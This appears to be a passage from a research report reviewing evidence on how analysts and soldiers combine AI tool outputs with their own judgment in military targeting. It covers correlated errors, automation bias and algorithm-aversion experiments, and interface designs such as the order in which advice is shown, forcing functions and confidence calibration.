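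In the 2026 data, results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Neither result shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, because researchers may tend to divide tasks that already suit collaboration.

### A more accurate tool or a more different one

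If the final decision always follows the person and the tool when they agree, the share of decisions the team gets right cannot exceed the share in which the person, the tool or both are right.

Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 80 vehicles out of 100. One tool gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are all on vehicles the analyst also gets wrong. The two disagree about ten vehicles, and the tool is right about all of them. The team can get 90 right by always deferring to the tool, and overriding it can't improve on that. A second tool gets only 80 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's. On average, both are wrong about only four vehicles, so the team could get 96 right.

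This is why independent errors matter more for complementarity than the tool's accuracy does. But the analyst still has to settle the disagreements. With the less accurate tool there are 32, and settling them by coin toss would bring the team back to 80. The endoscopists in the colorectal study settled 69 percent of their disagreements correctly. At that rate the analyst would settle 22 of the 32 correctly and reach 86, which beats both the analyst and this tool but falls short of the 90 that the analyst could reach by copying the more accurate tool. An armed force choosing a tool therefore has to know how well its analysts can tell whether they or the tool is right, as well as whether the tool's errors differ from theirs.

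Researchers can measure how much people's errors differ from machines'. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition software label 4,800 images, with visual noise added to make the task hard. They then estimated the correlation between different judges' confidence, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people or two machines, but about 0.4 between a person and a machine.

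In their model, adding a second, equally able judge multiplies the strength of the evidence by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two judges. The gain is about 8 percent when ρ = 0.7, about 20 percent when ρ = 0.4, and 41 percent when there is no correlation. A second person therefore adds less than a machine of the same quality, but pairing a person with the weakest software did not always beat pairing two people.

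In this study, a statistical model rather than a person combined the judgments. It had learned from images with known answers how much weight to give each judge, and it used people's stated confidence as well as their labels. The result shows that combining a person's judgment with a machine's can improve accuracy, but not that someone looking at a screen will combine them successfully.

### Counting the same evidence twice

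People who combine a tool's output with their own judgment have to work out how much of the output is new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much this can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people.

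Before any test, the odds of disease are 1 to 999. A flag is 70 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so a flag from the doctor raises the odds to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5 percent. If the AI independently flags the same person, the odds multiply by 70 again and the probability rises to 83.1 percent. If the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistakes that repetition for independent confirmation would be 83 percent sure of a diagnosis that has a 6.5 percent chance of being right. Looking for a few launchers among thousands of ordinary vehicles poses the same problem.

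Economists call it correlation neglect when someone treats overlapping evidence as independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model evidence as a collection of clues, with the overlap, λ, being the share of the tool's clues that the person already has. If the person and the tool are equally well informed, the ideal weight on each is 1/(1 + λ), so each gets full weight when they share no clues and half weight when they share all of them. Someone who neglects the correlation gives both full weight whatever the overlap.

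Counting the same evidence twice can make a person less accurate with a tool than without it. Suppose an analyst has ten equally useful clues about a vehicle and is right 80 percent of the time. The tool has five of the same clues. If the analyst adds the tool's evidence to their own, those five clues count twice, and accuracy falls to just under 79 percent by Kong and colleagues' formula. A slightly stronger tool can lower accuracy more than a weaker one, because it has more clues for the analyst to count twice. If a person gives the tool full weight, this loss is possible only when they already have more than half of the tool's clues.

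Double counting lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point here. It probably does more harm by making people too confident, as in the disease example. A commander who would otherwise have asked for another drone pass may skip it when the analyst and the tool seem to confirm each other.

The best evidence on whether professionals make this mistake comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them.

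The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The first error alone could not have caused the harm, because in their model a person who makes only that error still benefits from the AI.

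Kong and colleagues found a different balance when they applied their model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent, but the workers gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85 percent, below the 88 percent it scored alone. The data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap entirely, but could not show how much of it they noticed.

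The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The ChatBench workers had few of the same clues as the AI, about 7 percent of GPT-4o's by one estimate, so they had little evidence to count twice. The radiologists, however, worked from the same X-ray as their AI. An analyst who examines the same drone video as a tool is in much the same position as the radiologists. Any information the analyst has that the tool lacks, such as an informant's report, may be the analyst's most valuable contribution.

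Kong and colleagues also simulated what would happen if workers trusted the AI as much as its record justified. For GPT-4o, following it in 92 percent of disagreements instead of 70 percent would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to slightly below that of the AI alone. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad, whereas a rule based on confidence and past accuracy ignores the reasoning. An analyst whose tool shows only a label and a percentage has no reasoning to check.

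Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to the radiologist without the AI or to the AI without the radiologist. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol had already argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Armed forces that require a person to judge every target could withhold the tool's output in cases where it tends to mislead, but they could not leave the remaining cases to the tool alone.

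Training might reduce the errors instead. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds somewhat better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone if people got this feedback, and worse than the better of the two if they did not. The evidence is tentative because few of the experiments set out to test this difference, but it makes sense that people cannot learn when to trust a tool without finding out when it was wrong.

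Analysts would find this harder to arrange than experimenters do. They may learn from a damage assessment that a vehicle they called a launcher was a tanker, but the assessment won't cover launchers that they and the tool both dismissed, because nobody attacked those.

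## How soldiers and civilians weigh a machine's advice

Most of the evidence on complementarity comes from doctors and online workers. Only a few researchers have asked soldiers, or civilians playing the part, to weigh a machine's advice about a target, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people changed most of the answers that a robot contradicted, although its advice was random. In another, Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than a human analyst. In a third, labels on a gunner's screen made no measurable difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted as relying too much or too little on the advice, and in whether participants could check it.

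### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. In May 2025 they and a colleague repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with similar members of the public.

Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving an initial judgment, they usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the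 experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In the full sample of 9,000, people changed their answers more often when the source was supposedly well tested. Over-reliance followed a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident because they know a little, and was weaker among people who knew more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with only the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part for a tiny bonus in a compulsory course. The first three rows below cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could tell whether the AI was right by looking carefully at the aircraft.

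| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |

The percentages for switching are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives more useful figures. It predicts that, when the AI was wrong, 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of the cadets would switch to the AI's answer. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 and 4.4 to 12.1, do not overlap.

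Kahn and colleagues call the row below that "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was equally common in both groups, and much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half the trials, as the design implies, both groups failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten of the trials where it was right, and it would be very surprising if people rejected good advice that often. The count probably includes many people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, but someone who agrees with the AI from the start shows neither.

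By a rough calculation, if people's first answers were right as often as in the practice trials, the public would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the trials with right advice. They switched in 78, so they kept the wrong answer about 80 percent of the time. The cadets would have started wrong in only about 59 and switched in 29, so they kept the wrong answer about half the time, which would make them much less averse to the advice than the public. But the practice trials had no time pressure and hid nothing, so first answers in the main trials may have been right less often. If both groups had been right 65 percent of the time at first, the rates of keeping a wrong answer would be nearly the same, at 72 percent against 68. The published totals therefore aren't enough to tell whether the two groups were equally averse.

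The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is more robust because it holds under either assumption, but its cause is less clear. Members of the public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their own answer. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude test of skill.

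Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may help, though they don't claim to have shown this. In their model, knowing more about AI did not predict fewer errors. The groups also differed in ways other than training. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues correctly note that the aircraft were no easier to identify in 2025, but three years of using AI may have changed how readily people take its advice. The cadets were 72 percent male and attended a single American academy, while the public sample was 43 percent male and came from nine countries.

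The experiment also does not establish that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, meaning that it matched the tool's accuracy. Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so anyone who changed their mind less often would make fewer errors, whether from good judgment or stubbornness. The cadets changed their minds only about half as often as the public.

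One result does suggest that the cadets used judgment. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the source was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The cadets responded sensibly to what the experimenters told them, although the "well tested" source was no more accurate.

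Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made little difference. Cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time for an AI and 6.1 percent for a human, while the public switched 12.1 percent of the time for an AI and 11.1 percent for a human. Much of the apparent automation bias here may just be people's ordinary willingness to take advice.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants had almost no way to check a machine's advice. In the first, 135 participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot,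 either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. Nobody told them that the robot agreed with them at random half the time and disagreed the other half.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and their decision on whether to kill 62 percent of the time. Their initial judgments were right in 72 percent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy across all rounds would have been about 63 percent.

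Even so, they were selective about when they followed the robot. Assuming their initial accuracy was also 72 percent in the rounds where it disagreed, they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for the answers they reversed and 66 for those they kept. They had some idea of when they were guessing, but random advice still changed their minds often enough to seriously reduce their accuracy.

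Participants also became 16 percent more confident on average when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. This false reassurance would not show up in a count of wrong decisions.

Participants trusted the robot too much, given its real accuracy. But they could reasonably have thought it had the better memory, because their initial confidence averaged only 55 out of 100, the robot said its makers had programmed it to process images, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. The experiment is best read as a measure of how much a bad tool can harm people who can neither check its answers nor learn from the results.

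Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people changed their minds because the robot seemed competent, rather than out of deference to authority. That may be right, but participants rated the robot after the task, and those who had often followed it might have wanted to think well of it. The robot's physical presence in the room made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike one slightly more than the least humanlike one, and again reversed their answers in most cases of disagreement.

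Holbrook and colleagues did not have a human give the same random advice, so they cannot show that participants deferred to the robot because it was a machine. They also say they wanted an uncertain task that people would take seriously, not a model of real target identification.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a task closer to a commander's work in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a detailed replica of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting. Two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

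*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He gives the direction of the difference in approval but not its size, and with 2,015 participants even a small difference could be statistically significant.

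He is right that lawyers and ethicists have often assumed, with little evidence from soldiers, that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, and have overlooked research showing that people hesitate to rely on machines when the stakes are high. An earlier project description by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left both possibilities open. Officers might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worried about the machine's limits and about who would be accountable for errors.

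However, "aversion" means something different here than in the West Point study. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky compared approval of strikes across information sources, whereas Kahn and colleagues counted failures to switch to a right answer. Preferring a human analyst is only a mistake if the machine is at least as reliable. Analysts reportedly identify objects more accurately than Maven, so an American officer who trusted analysts more would be choosing sensibly.

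For the same reason, the result does not rule out rubber-stamping. Participants apparently did not defer to a machine more than to a person, but they might have deferred too much to both. An officer who approved 95 percent of the strikes recommended by human analysts and 90 percent of those recommended by software would count as averse to algorithms, but would still be checking very little. To find out whether officers examine recommendations, researchers would have to include some bad ones and count how many the officers rejected.

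The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But if explanations lead people to approve more strikes, that is an improvement only if the additional strikes are the right ones. If they make bad recommendations equally persuasive, they increase civilian harm.

These results are compatible with the Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets. People may consider a strike carefully when they know that researchers are studying them, and still hurry when there are dozens of names to get through and a superior is waiting. Kahn and colleagues, citing a report in the Washington Post, think the officers' accounts were probably wrong and that the errors came from the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

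### Labels on a gunner's screen

In 2024, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested AI support more limited than a recommendation to strike. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, who was covering a reconnaissance team and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person approached with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The trainee either clicked the mouse to shoot the person or let the clip finish.

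Some clips carried labels like those computer-vision software would produce, some correct and some wrong, and other clips had none. The first 54 trainees watched clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers thought the scenes might have been too easy to read, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect.

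When the video was clear, trainees made the correct decision 78.6 percent of the time with right labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. These results do not support the claim that labels prevent mistakes or that wrong labels cause them.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss why trainees may have disregarded the labels. The researchers had told the trainees beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. People may also trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels in later clips after noticing one mistake. That was reasonable, because the design made wrong labels as common as right ones.

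The results for blurred clips rule out an effect of the labels less firmly than the headline finding suggests. When a clip showed a person in military clothing with a rifle, the researchers' model estimates that trainees decided correctly 87 percent of the time with wrong labels and 70 percent with no labels. This difference was not statistically significant, and it is hard to see why a wrong label would help. But if a 17-point gap can be due to chance, the test was too small to rule out effects that would matter in combat.

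Trainees also felt that the labels mattered more when they could not see well. They said wrong labels had harmed their decision in 45 percent of cases with blurred video and 34 percent with clear video. They may have been mistaken about what influenced them, or the labels may have had effects that cancelled each other out.

The worst errors had little to do with AI. In one set of clips, the camera had an unusual shape. By the model's estimate, trainees who saw clear video decided correctly 94 percent of the time when the person in uniform held a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time when the person held the camera, meaning they shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras. An accurate label could have prevented these errors if the trainees had believed it.

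Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before firing. They report that decisions were correct 96 percent of the time when the right choice was to hold fire and 69 percent when it was to shoot. Those figures contradict the camera result. They would make sense if they instead meant that 96 percent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire and 69 percent of their decisions to shoot were correct. If so, 31 percent of shots were at someone who was not a threat, which suggests that the trainees were too quick to shoot and that ignoring the labels did not guarantee caution.

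### Saying that one trusts a machine

Some studies ask soldiers only about their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of officers at American war colleges and his earlier work with Robert Sparrow on cadets. In their summary, the officers and cadets trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the military should use and supervise it. Lushenko's 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a hypothetical case to see which ones affect people's answers. This is a good way to learn what would make officers say they trust a system, but it doesn't show what they would do if the system contradicted them.

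The West Point data suggest that people's stated trust in AI can differ from how they use its advice. On the whole, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed and were more worried about its dangers. Yet a larger majority of the cadets saw many benefits in AI, and their average score on the full set of trust questions was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 against 0.59). In the statistical model, that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An armed force that screened its analysts with a questionnaire about trust in AI might therefore learn very little about how they would use it.

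### Why the results differ

The main differences between the experiments are as follows.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 American cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes, in the easier rounds | Answers before and after advice | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
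| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 participants | No, except from memory | Answers before and after advice | Participants reversed 58 percent of answers when the robot disagreed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Only from the information supplied | Approval of strikes, by source | They approved fewer strikes when the source was AI |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes, by watching the video | Correct decisions, by type of label | No significant difference |

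None of the three military samples shows much over-reliance on machine advice. Only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same task, so it is too early to conclude that soldiers over-rely on machines less than civilians do.

Whether people could check the advice probably explains the differences between these studies better than anything else. The Australians could watch the person's hands, and the cadets could compare the wings with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a symbol they had seen for two-thirds of a second, and they gave up about half of their right answers when the robot disagreed. If the cadets' practice scores are any indication, the cadets gave up about 10 percent of theirs, and the public about 35 percent. An analyst looking at clear drone video of a possible launcher is more like the cadets, while one who receives a man's name and a score,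 with no time to go through the intelligence behind them, is closer to Holbrook's participants.

Kahn and colleagues also reasonably excluded from their analysis of errors the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice by eye. The cadets' low error rate therefore comes from the conditions in which wrong advice is easiest to resist. It may not carry over to snow, foliage or decoys, where analysts would find help most useful.

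Time pressure explains deference to the machine less well than one might expect. Holbrook's participants deferred most, even though they could study the final image for as long as they liked, while the cadets had at most ten seconds to identify an aircraft. The extra time was of little use to Holbrook's participants because they had nothing more to look at. The Australians had about 20 seconds and some found the clips slow, so their indifference to the labels may partly reflect having enough time to see for themselves.

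Expertise matters if it gives people a reason to keep their answer. The cadets were better than the public at recognising the aircraft, and Holbrook's participants were more likely to keep an answer when they were confident in it. But cadets and trainees are not experienced analysts, and only four of the 81 Australians had been in combat. Experience might make someone better at noticing a tool's mistakes or more inclined to dismiss a correct warning, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

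High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to kill on a machine's advice. The Israeli participants' preference for human sources was stronger when they expected more collateral damage. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian rather than as an enemy. But a machine can also advise against a strike, and then rejecting its advice is the dangerous choice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An experiment on stakes should therefore include cases in which the software identifies the target as civilian and a human analyst disagrees.

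The accuracy of the advice also limits the comparison. In the American, Australian and robot experiments, the advice was right about half the time, so people lost nothing on average by ignoring it. Real tools may be more accurate, which can make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a tool was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system identify 500 vehicles correctly may barely look at the next one. Ten or twelve rounds are too few to develop that habit, especially when the tool is wrong in about half of them.

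### What the experiments leave out

The experiments were short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that real situations can last for hours and that fatigue impairs decisions. A tired analyst might accept more of a tool's labels to save effort, or might learn to ignore the tool over a long shift full of false alarms.

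None of the researchers studied a chain of command at work either. A commander who asks for more targets, or a procedure that requires staff to follow the software unless they can prove it wrong, could cause many more errors than an individual's trust in machines. Kahn and colleagues argue that if the rules require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with the operator's automation bias. They suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which could vary the orders while keeping the tool the same.

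The participants also had little to fear from a mistake, since nobody would die and nobody would later ask them why they had overridden the system. An officer who fears an inquiry may follow the tool because it offers an excuse, or refuse to act on it because the order will carry the officer's name. No ethical experiment can make the consequences real, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend making the stakes clearer to participants in future, partly to see whether people use AI to shift the blame.

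All these experiments began by showing the participant a possible target. They could therefore reveal errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the tool did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure omission errors. These errors may be the most important to measure when software nominates the targets, because even an analyst who distrusts every label never sees what the software did not flag.

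## Keeping the analyst's judgment independent of the tool's

When software nominates targets, it determines what the analyst looks at. But an armed force can still decide whether the analyst sees the tool's label before examining the image, at the same time, or only after committing to a judgment. It can also decide what the tool displays, such as a label, a percentage, the supporting evidence or an argument. These choices largely determine whether the tool adds a second judgment or replaces the first. Almost all the controlled evidence on their effects comes from medicine and online experiments.

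### Before, together or after

People tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, participants saw a number, the anchor, either before or after background information, and then made an estimate. On a scale where 0 means the estimate equalled the anchor and 1 means it was as far from the anchor as the true value was, estimates averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. The preprint reports the difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8.

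Seeing the evidence first therefore weakened the anchor, even though nobody had to commit to an answer. This may not always happen, because *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people gave the latest evidence too much weight.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects professionals' judgments. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

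Seeing the AI's results at once improved accuracy when they were right and reduced it when they were wrong. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, the group that saw the results at once was 96 percent accurate when the AI was right, against 94 percent for the second group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 percent. Overall accuracy was almost the same (91 and 90 percent), but this is a crude measure here. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who always answered "absent" would have scored 93 percent.

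The provisional diagnosis added no measurable time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that a modest difference would not show up among 19 people. Requiring a first answer keeps the two judgments separate, but the AI's is wasted if people don't reconsider their own. This was the more serious problem, because the second group revised their diagnosis in only about 5 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed, whereas the endoscopists in the colorectal study switched in 53 percent.

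A randomised trial found a slight advantage for showing clinicians the AI's analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. The clinicians scored 75 percent without the AI, 82 percent when they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85 percent when they saw its analysis first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. They also took 631 seconds per case, compared with 723 for those who answered first and followed the instructions.

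In both studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people, so being drawn towards its answers helped them on average. That advantage could disappear with a weaker tool. If Maven identifies objects less accurately than analysts do, as Bloomberg reported, there is little reason to show its label first.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that clinicians can influence the AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In 48 percent of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the AI had gone first. The 3 percent is oddly low, given that those clinicians had seen the AI's list before writing their own, so the comparison needs repeating. Even so, there is a simple remedy, which is to have the software produce its finding before it receives the analyst's.

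When the software nominates images, hiding the yellow box is not enough, because analysts know that the software nominated every image they see. To get an independent first judgment, the armed force would have to mix in images that the software did not nominate. That takes extra work, but it gives analysts a chance to find launchers that the software missed.

### Measures that force deliberation

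Doctors and pilots have long used checklists, pauses and rules that make them consider an alternative before settling on an answer. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

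Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted the AI's suggestion. The results below combine the three forcing measures and cover cases where the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Followed the AI's choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
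| Forcing measure | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | not applicable | 49% |

Forcing measures reduced the harm from bad advice, but much of it remained. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 57 percent with them and 56 percent without. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, a rough calculation suggests that when it was right, participants chose correctly about 67 percent of the time with a forcing measure and 72 percent without one. The extra caution also made them reject some good advice. An armed force might accept that trade-off if bad advice could lead to an attack on civilians, but it should expect to lose some correct identifications.

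Users disliked these measures only mildly. They rated the system as more complex with them (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 without), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use it frequently were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an armed force should not choose a design by asking analysts which one they prefer. The measures helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. None of the three measures was clearly better than the others.

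The tool could also narrow the choice without recommending anything, though it can still mislead people. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares a recommended treatment with a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid. The list of options to avoid had the least influence, whether the advice was good or bad. Even so, when that list wrongly included a high-quality plan, the share of decisions in favour of such plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. The options to consider did not shift decisions significantly more when they were good than when they were poor.

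The analyst should also be able to give "I can't tell" as a first answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants suspended judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 percent of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among those who received advice to just 7 percent. For an analyst with blurred video, "I can't tell" may be the right answer and a reason to ask for another drone pass, but the analyst may never give that answer if the tool's label appears first.

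The tool could also argue for and against each hypothesis. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, suggests that language models could act as devil's advocates in planning groups, where rank and habit often silence dissent. Everett and colleagues' system also criticised each diagnosis, and listed where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary language model had found no significant improvement, and Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the difference. But 32 percent of the earlier participants had never used such software, compared with 8 percent of the later ones, and no group in the new trial worked without the critique, so the critique's own effect is unknown.

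None of these measures helps much when the analyst and the tool make the same mistake for the same reason. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people move, which may flag a civilian whose disability affects how they walk. An analyst with similar ideas about what looks threatening would probably agree, even after a delay. Greipl accepts that time and other restrictions may reduce such risks but considers them unlikely to be enough.

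### What a confidence figure has to mean

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it labels 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 80 percent confidence. If about 80 of them are launchers, the tool is calibrated for those labels. If only 60 are, its stated confidence is too high, and an analyst who takes it at face value will be overconfident in the labels.

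The AI in Fogliato and colleagues' study flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60 percent, but only 52 percent of its flags were right. If the confidence figures had been calibrated, at least 60 percent would have been right. The result shows that calibration depends on the cases. It does not prove that the tool was badly calibrated in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images and had warned the radiologists not to read the figures as probabilities.

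A change in how common the target is can be enough to make a tool's confidence figures wrong. Suppose developers test a tool on vehicles of which half are launchers, and it correctly labels 80 percent of the launchers but also labels 20 percent of the other vehicles as launchers. Its launcher labels are then right 80 percent of the time. In a district where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, 1,000 vehicles include 50 launchers and 950 others. The tool labels 40 of the launchers and 190 of the others as launchers. Only 40 of those 230 labels, or 17 percent, are right, although the software hasn't changed and the screen may still show 80 percent. An armed force would need to check the figures against known cases from each new area.

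To be useful, a figure has to be calibrated and also higher for launchers than for tankers. A tool that gave every vehicle in that district a 5 percent chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find one.

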